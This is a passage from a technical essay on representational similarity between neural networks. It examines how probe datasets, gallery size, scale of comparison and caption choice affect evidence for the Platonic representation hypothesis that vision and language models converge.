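Input similarity is a poor explanation for the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. It raises the scores of untrained networks, so it should make weak models look alike, but the 2024 comparison found that weak models differed from one another. Input similarity could instead hide a real trend, which may be partly why Huh and colleagues found so little of one with CKA. Comparing their 78 vision models again with the corrected score would test this guess. Input similarity is an even poorer explanation for the cross-modal result,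 because pixels and words don't share a set of raw similarities that both kinds of model could inherit.

### A network that looks at one pixel

Subtracting raw similarity doesn't help when two networks have learned different things. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems designed to use different features and looked for conditions under which their similarity scores would still be high.

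In the simplest case, Dujmović and colleagues use points in a plane, 50 in each of two clusters. One system's kernel depends only on the distance between two points, and the other's only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters are centred on (1,8) and (8,1), points in different clusters are both far apart and at a wide angle, about 76° for the centres, so the two kernel matrices are highly correlated. Dujmović and colleagues then moved the centres to (1,1) and (8,8) and widened the clusters. The centres are still 9.9 apart but now lie in the same direction from the origin, so a large distance no longer implies a wide angle, and the correlation is low. As in the earlier example of shape and colour, the agreement depends on the items chosen. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and its change from one set of items to another a modulation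 effect.

They repeated the demonstration with image classifiers. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and others on copies of the same images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified perfectly when it was present and were near chance when it was absent, so they evidently relied on it alone.

The positions of the pixels mattered a great deal. In one version, Dujmović and colleagues searched for ten positions whose distances from each other matched the distances between the ten categories in the normal network. On images with the pixel, RSA between the one-pixel network and the normal network was about as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the category distances, and it was low in every version when the pixel was removed.

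One possible objection is that this coincidence took an optimisation algorithm to arrange. Dujmović and colleagues partly answer it in their last experiment, which used a popular set of images in six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects, and recordings from human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They placed the pixels by hand, without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and away from those for inanimate ones, and kept the pixels for faces close together. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse. The results were similar with recordings from macaques, but for those they had again fitted the pixel positions to the neural data.

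The hand-placed version is more worrying because it needs no fine-tuning. Any feature that differs more between animals and objects than between faces and bodies could produce the same score. Bosch and colleagues point out that models with very different architectures and training all match neural data about equally well, as one would expect if such scores mostly reflected broad categories.

Other work also finds that similarity scores can fail to reflect what networks compute. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained many small networks to output two features of varying difficulty, so it was known which networks computed the same thing. The networks' RSA scores departed substantially from this known pattern of shared computation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* similarly concludes that alignment scores in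 general can't distinguish two networks with the same circuits from two whose combined output merely looks the same.

### What goes together in photographs

Ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, contain many correlated features even though nobody adds diagnostic pixels to them. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ in all three from aeroplanes and ships. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape would both put dogs near cats and far from ships. A third network could rely on backgrounds, such as the water around ships. On a probe dataset of such photographs, the three networks could have high similarity scores with one another.

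The same could happen between images and captions. A vision model might group underwater photographs because they are blue, while a language model groups their captions because they contain the names of fish. The two models would then have the same neighbours even if they had no shared representation of fish.

How much this matters depends on the score. Agreement about a few broad categories can produce a very high CKA or RSA, because most pairs of items come from different categories. The neighbour score is more demanding, but broad agreement can still raise it. If a vision model and a language model both sorted the 1,024 pairs of WIT-1024 into the same 16 topics of 64 items, and agreed on nothing within a topic, each item's ten neighbours would be a random draw from the other 63 items in its topic. The expected overlap would be $10/63$, or about 0.16, which is about the highest score in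 the 2024 experiment. The real models may well agree about finer things than topics, since WIT-1024 may not divide up so neatly, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

Dujmović and colleagues show that such confounds are possible and plausible, but not that they explain any published result. Testing that would mean removing candidate features from the images one at a time, which is hard when a photograph contains so many. They recommend using more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that change one feature while holding the others fixed. Another approach is to examine what produces a similarity score. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of 0.55 between human judgements and a classifier's representations of object images, then compares the individual dimensions because the correlation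 alone doesn't show what drives the agreement.

### Picking stimuli for agreement or disagreement

If the items have this much influence, a researcher should be able to raise or lower the score by choosing them. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) did so in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* by selecting stimuli on which models agreed strongly or weakly. Averages over a whole probe dataset hide this variation, so two laboratories could compare the same models on natural photographs and reach different conclusions because one collection happened to contain more high-agreement images.

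*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) gives every image a universality score, which measures how well many models agree about that image after fitted transformations map their representations into a common space. The score depends on the images used for fitting as well as on the image being scored. When the transformations were fitted only on animal images, the scores for animal images had little correlation with those from transformations fitted without animals. The choice of dataset had much less effect on how far different pools of models agreed about which images are universal. This pattern of agreement was nearly the same for ImageNet and for THINGS, another collection of object photographs, with a correlation of about 0.99.

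Measured similarity between brain areas also varies with the images used. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses recordings of macaque visual cortex responses to more than 22,000 images to compare brain areas on particular classes of image. The scale of the measured distance between areas differed from class to class. The estimates changed with the number of images and neurons in a similar way for each class, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

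The choice of items can also make equivalent systems look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if that cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ doesn't change what the neurons can do, because a linear readout can recover the input exactly for any $\varphi$.

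The kernel matrix does change, however. For the test inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the entry for two adjacent directions is

$$\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

which is 0 when $\varphi = 0$ and 0.5 when $\varphi = 45°$. Linear CKA between these two versions is 0.82, although they are equally good codes for the same thing. If the only test inputs are 0° and 180°, the kernel matrices are identical for every $\varphi$, because opposite directions never activate the same neuron. The four-item probe dataset shows a difference that has no effect on the task, and the two-item one hides it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find the same phenomenon in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is less obvious.

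### Images unlike the training data

A probe dataset can also be unsuitable because it differs too much from the networks' training data. *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* compared brain activity with seven ImageNet networks on 92 pictures of objects cut out and placed on a grey background. ImageNet photographs have natural backgrounds, and the 92 pictures clustered in a remote part of the networks' representation space. They were all nearly alike by correlation distance, so the table of dissimilarities was poor. The study corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for 368 other images of the same categories. CKA's centring step would have removed most of this common offset, but RSA with correlation distance has no such step, so a shift in the images can distort its score badly while barely affecting CKA.

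Brown and colleagues' *Wild comparisons* (2024), which Ciernik and colleagues cite, also examines how shifted inputs affect similarity.

At least one informal test of the Platonic hypothesis has used such images. It repeated part of the 2024 analysis of vision models on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to fall outside the ImageNet distribution. Its conclusion was that the hypothesis held on these photographs but not on randomly generated images. The ImageNet-O result is mildly encouraging but thin evidence. The test looked at how alignment scores under various metrics correlate with one another, which shows whether the metrics agree about the models, but not whether stronger models are more alike. ImageNet-O also consists of real photographs, with the usual regularities of light, texture and background, so it differs from ImageNet less than satellite images or tissue slides do. The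 failure on random images is unsurprising, because they contain nothing a model could have learned.

### When the dataset is a confound

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth define a confound as a factor that can systematically alter the outcome of an analysis and must therefore be considered when interpreting it. They add that a confound "may be either a bug or a feature", depending on the scientific goal. The same regularity in the images can thus be a confound for one claim and not for another. We can say that a dataset confounds a similarity score, with respect to some claim, if its items would have produced much the same score even if the claim were false.

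The score measures how similarly two networks arrange these thousand photographs, so the claim that they arrange them alike can't be confounded in this sense. The claim that training made the networks alike is confounded if untrained networks get the same score. The claim that they use the same features is confounded if shape and texture go together in the photographs. The claim that they would also agree on other images is confounded by any regularity found only in this collection.

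The Platonic hypothesis is mostly about kernels rather than features or mechanisms, so its defenders have an answer to the mimic effect. Dujmović and colleagues discuss the philosophical position behind this answer, which is that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. If so, two systems with the same arrangement have the same representations by definition, whatever features they use. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that the modulation effect is still a problem on this view. The one-pixel network matched the normal one only when the pixel was present, so the two never had the same kernel over images in general.

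A stronger reply is that structure in the images is what the networks are supposed to learn. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, the shared kernel is based on how often things appear together. Boats do appear with water, so a network that places them near each other has learned something true. A researcher who removes this structure, by regression or by testing on boats in car parks, may discard the knowledge the hypothesis is about. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that if trained networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, studying them may also be a way to study that structure and the processes that generate it. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) provides some support. It examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks of many designs and found a shared set that these networks use for natural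 images. The shared dimensions capture semantic properties as well as low-level image statistics, so raw pixel similarity can't fully explain what the networks have in common.

Cui and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect their correction to make little difference when all the images come from a single domain, and they note that in some neuroscience applications input similarity is a feature that should be kept.

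The reply seems right about boats and water, because someone who collected new images in another way would still find boats on water. It seems wrong about the diagnostic pixel, since the new images wouldn't have a coloured pixel in the same corner. Many cases fall in between, such as tight cropping, plain backgrounds and the choice of which objects get a picture on Wikipedia. These are real regularities in how people make and select photographs, rather than in the things photographed. Whether agreement about them counts as agreement about reality is the same question that divides Huh and colleagues from their philosophical critics.

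Two networks can appear similar because they detect different features that really do tend to occur together. A network that recognises boats and one that recognises water will respond alike to nearly every holiday photograph, but differently to a boat on a trailer. The strict version of the hypothesis, with equal kernels for all inputs, requires them to match on the trailer image too. Holiday photographs are still a good probe dataset for a version that covers only typical inputs.

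The regression is less destructive than the reply suggests, at least for networks that have fully converged. If two kernel matrices are identical, their remainders after the regression are too, so the corrected score is still 1 unless the remainders are zero. A large drop after correction therefore shows that the networks differ in something other than input similarity, but it doesn't show whether the part they shared was learned or came directly from the pixels. In the example with $3K^0 + E_1$ and $3K^0 + E_2$, the score falls from 0.9 to 0 in either case. Running untrained networks of the same design on the same images would help distinguish these cases, because any agreement beyond theirs has to come from training.

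Testing untrained networks can't show which features the trained ones use. To show this, the probe dataset needs ordinary photographs as well as items that separate features that usually occur together, such as boats without water and water without boats. Neither the Places-365 photographs nor the Wikipedia pairs in the 2024 experiments were selected this way.

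## Enlarging the probe set from a thousand items to 15 million

WIT-1024 is a small sample from a collection of more than three million images with English captions. An item's ten nearest neighbours depend on which other items are in the gallery. In *Back Into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros enlarged the gallery to 15 million items, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model almost disappeared. They released the paper in April 2026 and have since revised it, keeping this result but softening some of their conclusions.

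### Neighbours in a sparse gallery

One caption in WIT-1024, "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", refers to a Dutch island. *Back Into Plato's Cave* lists the captions that a language model places nearest to this caption. Within WIT-1024, they describe a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain, a street in Vienna and a brewpub, because the gallery contains nothing closer. In a gallery of a million Wikipedia items, they describe a beach and a national park on the same island, and several other lighthouses.

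Enlarging the gallery can give each model closer neighbours and still reduce agreement between the models. One item is a photograph of the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80, taken in Warwick. In the smallest gallery, the nearest caption belongs to a 1995 Holden station wagon. Among 50,000 items it belongs to a 2017 Volvo S90, and from 500,000 items onwards it belongs to a Volvo S80 in Warwick photographed from the front. This last match is reasonable for a language model because the two S80 captions are nearly identical. But the front of a car looks quite different from the rear, so a vision model may reasonably match the photograph to a different car in the same pose. In a small gallery, both models might select the same car because few others are available.

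Koepke and colleagues measured how close the neighbours were, using the average cosine similarity between the WIT-1024 items and their neighbours:

| Gallery | DINOv2, $k=1$ | DINOv2, $k=10$ | OpenLLaMA, $k=1$ | OpenLLaMA, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-1024 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.502 | 0.400 |
| One million Wikipedia items | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.701 |

For both models, the ten nearest neighbours from the large gallery are closer than the single nearest neighbour from the small one. The 2024 score therefore measured agreement about items that were only roughly alike.

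### From 1,024 items to 15 million

In the main experiment, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery. The largest gallery came from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. They first removed repeated captions and nearly identical images, because a duplicate gives both models the same trivial neighbour. They used the base version of DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA.

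Two unrelated models would share about $k/n$ of their neighbours in a gallery of $n$ items. Dividing each score by this figure gives the last column:

| Gallery | $k$ | Score | Expected by chance | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-1024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| WIT-1024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million LAION items | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | about 12,000 |
| 15 million LAION items | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | about 15,000 |

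At $k=10$ the score fell by a factor of 17, while its ratio to chance rose from 14 to about 12,000. The ratio is a poor guide here because it can be very large even when the overlap is tiny. At $k=1$, a score of 0.001 means that the nearest neighbour was the same in both models for one query out of 1,024. The few matches in the largest galleries are mostly near-duplicates that the filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

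The score falls much more slowly than it would if the models agreed only on broad topics. Agreement on 16 such topics could explain a score of 0.16 on WIT-1024. But each topic would grow with the gallery, so the score would fall in inverse proportion to the gallery's size, to about 0.00001 at 15 million items. The measured score is 0.008. Either the models agree on much finer categories, or the missed duplicates account for the difference.

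Koepke and colleagues also let $k$ grow with the gallery, keeping it at $n/100$, so a gallery of a million used 10,000 neighbours. The score then stayed roughly level, as we should expect if the added items come from the same source. The nearest 1% of Wikipedia captions is much the same group however many captions we sample, so a larger sample only makes the measured overlap more precise. If $k$ is fixed at ten, the neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand items but the nearest 0.001% of a million.

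The global scores, CKA and RSA, also didn't change much on the ImageNet validation set as the gallery grew from 1 to 49 images per class, while the neighbour score at fixed $k$ fell.

### Checks with other models and other media

Matching neighbours at a fixed $k$ gets harder for any two models as the gallery grows, so the fall might not have been specific to comparing vision with language. Koepke and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of the queries, whatever the gallery size. Two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. None of the same-modality pairs lost more than about half its score, while the score between vision and language at $k=1$ fell about fiftyfold.

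Two sizes of one model have a lot in common besides their input, so the fairest comparison is between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which have different training recipes. They agreed less than the related pairs did, but their agreement was much more stable as the gallery grew than the agreement between vision and language models. A large gallery therefore doesn't by itself make two models disagree.

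The choice of layers could also have affected the result, because the main experiment selected the best pair of layers on WIT-1024 and kept it for the larger galleries. Choosing the layers again at each size up to a million gave the same downward trend. Using larger versions of both models, replacing DINOv2 with CLIP, and replacing OpenLLaMA with Gemma or Mistral also gave this trend. Long machine-written captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

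The revised paper adds smaller tests that pair the language model Gemma-2-9b with a video encoder, VideoMAE-v2, and with an audio encoder, Dasheng. The number of queries stays at 1,000 while each gallery grows from 1,000 to 100,000 items. For both encoders, the score falls at fixed $k$ and stays stable at $k=n/100$.

With 1,000 items, better language models agreed slightly more with the video encoder but barely more with the audio encoder. The audio captions are very short, which may hide a trend. Each test used only one encoder, so these results are better evidence about the effect of gallery size than about video or audio models in general.

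### The crossing law

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the score falls at least partly because the scale of comparison changes. Adding items while keeping $k=10$ brings the tenth neighbour closer to the query, so the score compares the models over shorter distances, where they can disagree even if they agree over longer ones.

For example, suppose a query has ten other items at distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 in model A. Model B's distances are the same, except that some are 0.8 larger. The gaps between items in model A are all 1, so adding 0.8 can't change their order. With $k=2$, the query has the same two nearest neighbours in both models, so the score is 1.

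With the gaps filled in, 100 items lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10. Model B adds 0.8 to the distance of every other item, starting with the nearest. Model A's two nearest neighbours are the items at 0.1 and 0.2. Model B moves the first of these out to 0.9, and the item at 0.4 takes its place, so the score drops to 0.5.

With $k=20$, the same share of the gallery as before, the items at 2.2 and 2.4 replace those at 1.7 and 1.9, and the other 18 neighbours stay the same.

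| Items in the gallery | $k$ | Shared neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |

The models disagree by the same amount in every row. A shift of 0.8 has no effect when neighbouring items are 1 apart and a large effect when they are 0.1 apart. The shift matters only near the edge of a neighbourhood 2 units wide.

Shi and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem they call the crossing law. It applies to the $k$ items nearest a query in model A and any cutoff distance in model B. If $X$ of those neighbours lie beyond the cutoff in model B and $Y$ other items lie within it, the number of neighbours that change between the models is always between $X$ and $Y$. In the example with $k=20$ and a cutoff of 2.4, $X$ and $Y$ are both 2, so exactly two neighbours change.

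For randomly sampled items, choose the cutoff at which $X$ and $Y$ have the same expected value, $\kappa$. Under fairly mild conditions, the expected number of changed neighbours then differs from $\kappa$ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, so that

$$\text{expected share of neighbours in common} \approx 1 - \frac{\kappa}{k}$$

The law therefore reduces a neighbour score to a count of items that cross the edge of the neighbourhood. Stretching the distances in one model doesn't change this count as long as their order stays the same.

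The guarantee is loose when $k$ is small. A score of 0.135 at $k=10$ means that the models share about 1.35 of ten neighbours, and the law allows an error of about two neighbours in that case. The law explains why the scale matters, but it can't predict the scores in the main experiment with any precision. Shi and colleagues planned to test its predictions on new data, but dropped the test because none of their methods for estimating the required distances passed a preliminary check.

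They did measure the effect of scale on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, using sets of 256 to 16,384 images. At $k=10$, the median score for 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They summarised the speed of the fall by a slope $b$, where the score is roughly proportional to $n^b$. The last column below uses these slopes to work out how much of a score would remain after a 64-fold enlargement:

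| Models compared | Median slope | Share of the score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One language model trained from different random weights | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The scores were much steadier when $k$ grew in proportion to the gallery. At the same value of $k/n$, the median scores for $k=100$ were within 4% of those for $k=10$, though scores for $k=1$ differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues confirmed this stability for $k=10$ and $k=100$ in a preregistered test that used sentence encoders in place of the language models.

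If vision and language models agreed only on a fixed set of broad topics, the slope would be about −1, because the number of items in each topic would grow in proportion to the gallery. The slope of −0.57 suggests that the models also share some finer structure, unless COCO itself contains many near-duplicates.

But a change of scale can't fully explain the drop, because every type of pair went through the same change and only some scores fell steeply. The crossing law doesn't require scores to fall. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as the gallery grows, the score approaches 1 for models whose distances match up to a local rescaling, and 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. The fall between vision and language fits the second case, which means that these models really do have different close neighbours. The reply explains why WIT-1024 didn't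 reveal this difference.

### Categories and individual images

In their first version, Koepke and colleagues reported that vision and language models usually find an ImageNet neighbour of the right class but rarely the same image. The revised version examines this difference in more detail, giving the vision models the ImageNet validation photographs and the language models a long description of each one. It compares the score between vision and language models with a ceiling, the score that two vision models reach on the same photographs. These scores are corrected for chance, except in the truncation analysis described below.

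| Score | Vision–language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | 84% of the weakest vision pair's score |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for the finest structure. The table only partly supports this, because similarity within classes comes about as close to its ceiling as similarity between class averages does. The gap is largest for the ordering of all image pairs, more than 99.9% of which join images from different classes. The models seem to differ most in how they relate individual images to images of other classes, such as whether a particular spaniel is closer to a particular cat or a particular sofa.

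Stronger support for the distinction comes from another analysis, which keeps only each model's largest principal components and then adds the smaller ones back. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with three components and 0.55 with all of them. CKA hardly changed, because the three largest components account for 80% of its weight. This helps explain why the two kinds of model look so similar under CKA.

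The smaller components contain structure that models with the same kind of input share. Koepke and colleagues found that adding these components lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models. They also argue that the components aren't simply noise because adding them brings each model's truncated arrangement closer to its own full arrangement. This argument is less convincing, because adding every component restores the full arrangement even if the smaller ones are noise.

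Across 12 language models, RSA fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images and by 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages, so averaging over each class removes much, but not all, of the disagreement.

### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would agree more with vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on WIT-1024 with 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 paper and 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS. All have public weights, since the test requires their internal activations.

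For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the original 19 models, predicting the neighbour score with DINOv2 from the benchmark result. They then applied the line to the newer models and computed

$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's measured score, $\hat{a}_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{a}$ is the average for the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better. These are the results, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2:

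| Benchmark | $R^2$, original 19 models | $R^2_{\text{new}}$, 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The abstract of the paper's first version said that the trend doesn't hold for newer models. The revised text says more cautiously that it partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext and levels off on the reasoning benchmarks. With CKA and RSA in place of the neighbour score, the original trend lines didn't fit the newer models on any of the six benchmarks, though CKA had shown only a weak trend among the original models.

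A negative $R^2_{\text{new}}$ doesn't by itself show that alignment has stopped rising. For example, three newer models might score 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 where the line predicts 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. Alignment would then be rising exactly as fast as predicted, but $R^2_{\text{new}}$ would be −23 because every score is 0.04 below the line. The plots are better evidence of a plateau, because models stronger than the best of the original 19 don't have higher neighbour scores. Curves fitted to CKA and RSA without assuming a straight line also flatten.

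Newer language models departed from the earlier trend even without additional training to follow instructions or reason step by step, so such training is probably not the main cause, though it could have made some models less similar to vision models. A limit in the vision models is harder to rule out. Similarity levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but these belong to one family, and Koepke and colleagues leave testing improvements to language and vision models together to future work.

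The positive correlation that Herbst and colleagues found between MMLU accuracy and alignment on WIT is consistent with this, since a correlation across all the models can stay positive even if alignment levels off among the strongest.

This trend also depends on the size of the gallery. With a million items and $k=10$, the differences between language models narrowed and the trend seen on WIT-1024 largely vanished. The first version therefore suggested that the trend might result from the sparse gallery. The revised version adds that the trend returns at a million items when $k=n/100$, so it exists at that scale, but only for broad neighbourhoods.

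### Whether convergence requires fine-grained agreement

Both groups accept that, as $n$ grows, the score falls if $k$ is fixed and stays roughly stable if $k/n$ is fixed. They also agree that the 2024 evidence comes from the broader of these two scales, with $k/n$ close to 1/100. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues used about the same scale when they found that neighbour agreement remains after correcting for chance.

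Koepke and colleagues hold that two models have the same representation only if they also agree on fine detail, and they expect vision and language models to remain different. Shi and colleagues think conclusions about the hypothesis conflict because researchers applied different tests to the same models. In their view, a neighbour score at one scale can't be used to determine what the models share at another.

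This disagreement makes little difference to the strict version of the hypothesis. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, ideal learners agree on every distance, so they would have the same neighbours at every scale. Shi and colleagues make this point too, and describe neighbour overlap as a test much weaker than the claim it was meant to support. Current vision and language models fail even this weaker test in large galleries, so they haven't converged in the strict sense.

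The result is less damaging to a version of the hypothesis in which models come to share only a broad arrangement of the world, since that agreement survives in large galleries. It also fits Huh and colleagues' more modest proposal that the information two inputs share limits how high alignment can be. Photographs and captions often differ in the details needed for fine distinctions. The Volvo's caption gives the car's year and the town, which may be impossible to tell from the photograph, while the photograph shows reflections and a background that the caption omits. Koepke and colleagues reply that longer descriptions narrow the gap only up to a point, which they take as a sign that the models organise the same information differently.

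Convergence also means that agreement rises as models improve, so low agreement today doesn't rule it out. The trend from weaker to stronger models is more relevant, and at a million items with $k=10$ it had largely vanished. This counts against convergence on fine detail, but the scores were so small that differences between models would be hard to see. The relative increase from weaker to stronger models would therefore be more informative than the raw gap. Shi and colleagues propose measuring the trend at several values of $k/n$, which would show at what level of detail agreement increases as models improve.

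## Changing the captions and the pairing of images with text

The caption of a harbour photograph might be "Harbour, 2009" or a whole paragraph about the boats, the weather and the buildings. The choice of caption changes the language model's vector but not the vision model's. A cross-modal score therefore depends on what the captions say. It also depends on how many captions and images are treated as matching.

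### Longer captions and a proposed ceiling

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of caption length on Densely Captioned Images, a collection of photographs with long descriptions. They used a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to shorten each description to a set number of words while keeping as much of the important visual information as possible. Averaged over their vision and language models, the alignment between photographs and captions was higher when the captions were longer.

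The result fits their more modest version of the hypothesis, in which shared information limits alignment. The proposed ceiling depends on the models' capacity and on the mutual information between the images $X$ and the captions $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the pointwise mutual information averaged over images paired with their own captions. It is zero if the captions give no information about their images, and it grows as captions narrow down which image they belong to. A summary can't contain more information about a photograph than the description it came from, so shortening the captions this way can't increase $I(X;Y)$.

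Such a ceiling could be low. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of 50 subjects, 20 of each, with captions that name only the subject, and a vision model groups the photographs by subject but also registers their details. The language model's ten nearest neighbours for each caption are then a random selection from the 19 other captions with the same subject, so the expected neighbour score is $10/19$, or 0.53, even if both models are perfect. With ten subjects of 100 photographs each, it is $10/99$, or 0.10, which is lower than the best scores on WIT-1024.

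The proposal has no formula for turning mutual information into a maximum score, and shared information alone can't guarantee a high score. *Back Into Plato's Cave* gives the example of writing an image's pixel values as text. The text would contain everything in the image but lose the structure that makes language useful, and a language model would be unlikely to arrange these strings the way a vision model arranges pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the maximum matters in practice. They note that CLIP's training objective favours only the information that images and captions share, yet CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks.

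### Where richer captions stop helping

Koepke and colleagues also varied the length of the descriptions in their ImageNet comparison of DINOv2 with 12 language models. Agreement rose with length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Within a class, agreement on the order of the photographs stopped improving at about 100 words.

Longer captions also raised similarity on WIT-1024 when the captions were newly written by machine. RSA between vision and language rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain beyond about 250 words. RSA between language models given these new captions was 0.92 to 0.99, whatever the length. With the original Wikipedia captions, RSA between two language models from different families was only 0.75. Some of the low agreement in the 2024 experiment therefore probably comes from captions so terse or noisy that even language models represent them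 differently.

Koepke and colleagues conclude from this plateau that the models organise the same information differently. I think their conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. A 500-word description may repeat much of what a 250-word description contains, so the plateau could occur even if the captions still leave out details. The comparison with pairs of vision models also favours those pairs, because both models receive exactly the same pixels, while no caption contains all the information in its photograph.

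### Several captions or images for each item

The experiments so far used one caption per image, but many captions can suit the same photograph, and vice versa. *Back Into Plato's Cave* tests these many-to-many pairings with CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The researchers first added captions while keeping the images fixed, then added images while keeping the prompts fixed. They counted a match when the retrieved items came from the same source, even if the exact caption or image differed.

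The neighbour score fell in both cases, at $k=1$, $k=10$ and $k=n/100$. This is probably because a caption's closest neighbours are often other captions of the same image, while an image's nearest neighbour has to be a different image. With 11 captions per image, the other ten captions of the same image could fill all ten places at $k=10$.

Koepke and colleagues interpret this fall as a limitation of the score, not as evidence that the models disagree. They also tried a version of the score that fixes the radius of the neighbourhood instead of the number of neighbours, and treats all items from one source as one. This version stayed stable as they added captions or images.

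He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, found that alignment increased as they averaged the vectors of more captions or images. In one test, they used up to five captions per image from COCO, where each photograph has five captions by different people. In another, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce five images for each caption.

They used 1,000 samples, eight pairs of a DINOv2 model with a BLOOM or OpenLLaMA model, and a different measure of alignment. They fitted a ridge regression (a linear prediction with a penalty on large weights) from one model's vectors to the other's, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out samples. A regression can stretch some directions and shrink others, so this score can be high even when the samples' nearest neighbours differ between the two models.

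### Why averaging and separate matching disagree

The two studies differ in both the score and the treatment of the extra captions, but the treatment alone can produce opposite results. Suppose a vision model places four images at 0, 20, 45 and 65 on a line. Each image has two captions, and the language model places one of them 4 units too low and the other 4 units too high:

| Image | Vision model | First caption | Second caption | Average of both captions |
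|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 49 | 41 | 45 |
| D | 65 | 61 | 69 | 65 |

In the vision model, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are C and D. With only the first captions, B's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 25, rather than A, at 28. The other three items have the same nearest neighbour as in the vision model, so the score at $k=1$ is 0.75. With only the second captions, C's nearest neighbour is B instead of D, and the score is again 0.75. Averaging over the two captions cancels these errors and raises the score to 1.

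If we treat all eight captions as separate items, the two captions of each image are 8 apart and every other caption is at least 12 away. Each caption's nearest neighbour is the other caption of the same image, so the score is 0. If we exclude that caption as a possible neighbour, the score returns to 0.75, the same as with one caption per image. The language model's vectors are the same throughout, so the scores of 0, 0.75 and 1 differ only because of how we count the captions.

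He and colleagues suggest that averaging removes noise specific to images or text and leaves a more universal core of meaning. A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) makes the first part of this more precise. The theorem isn't limited to JEPAs, which are models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It divides what an encoder responds to into the scene $z$, which an image and its caption share, and a "nuisance", such as the choice of words or the camera's viewpoint.

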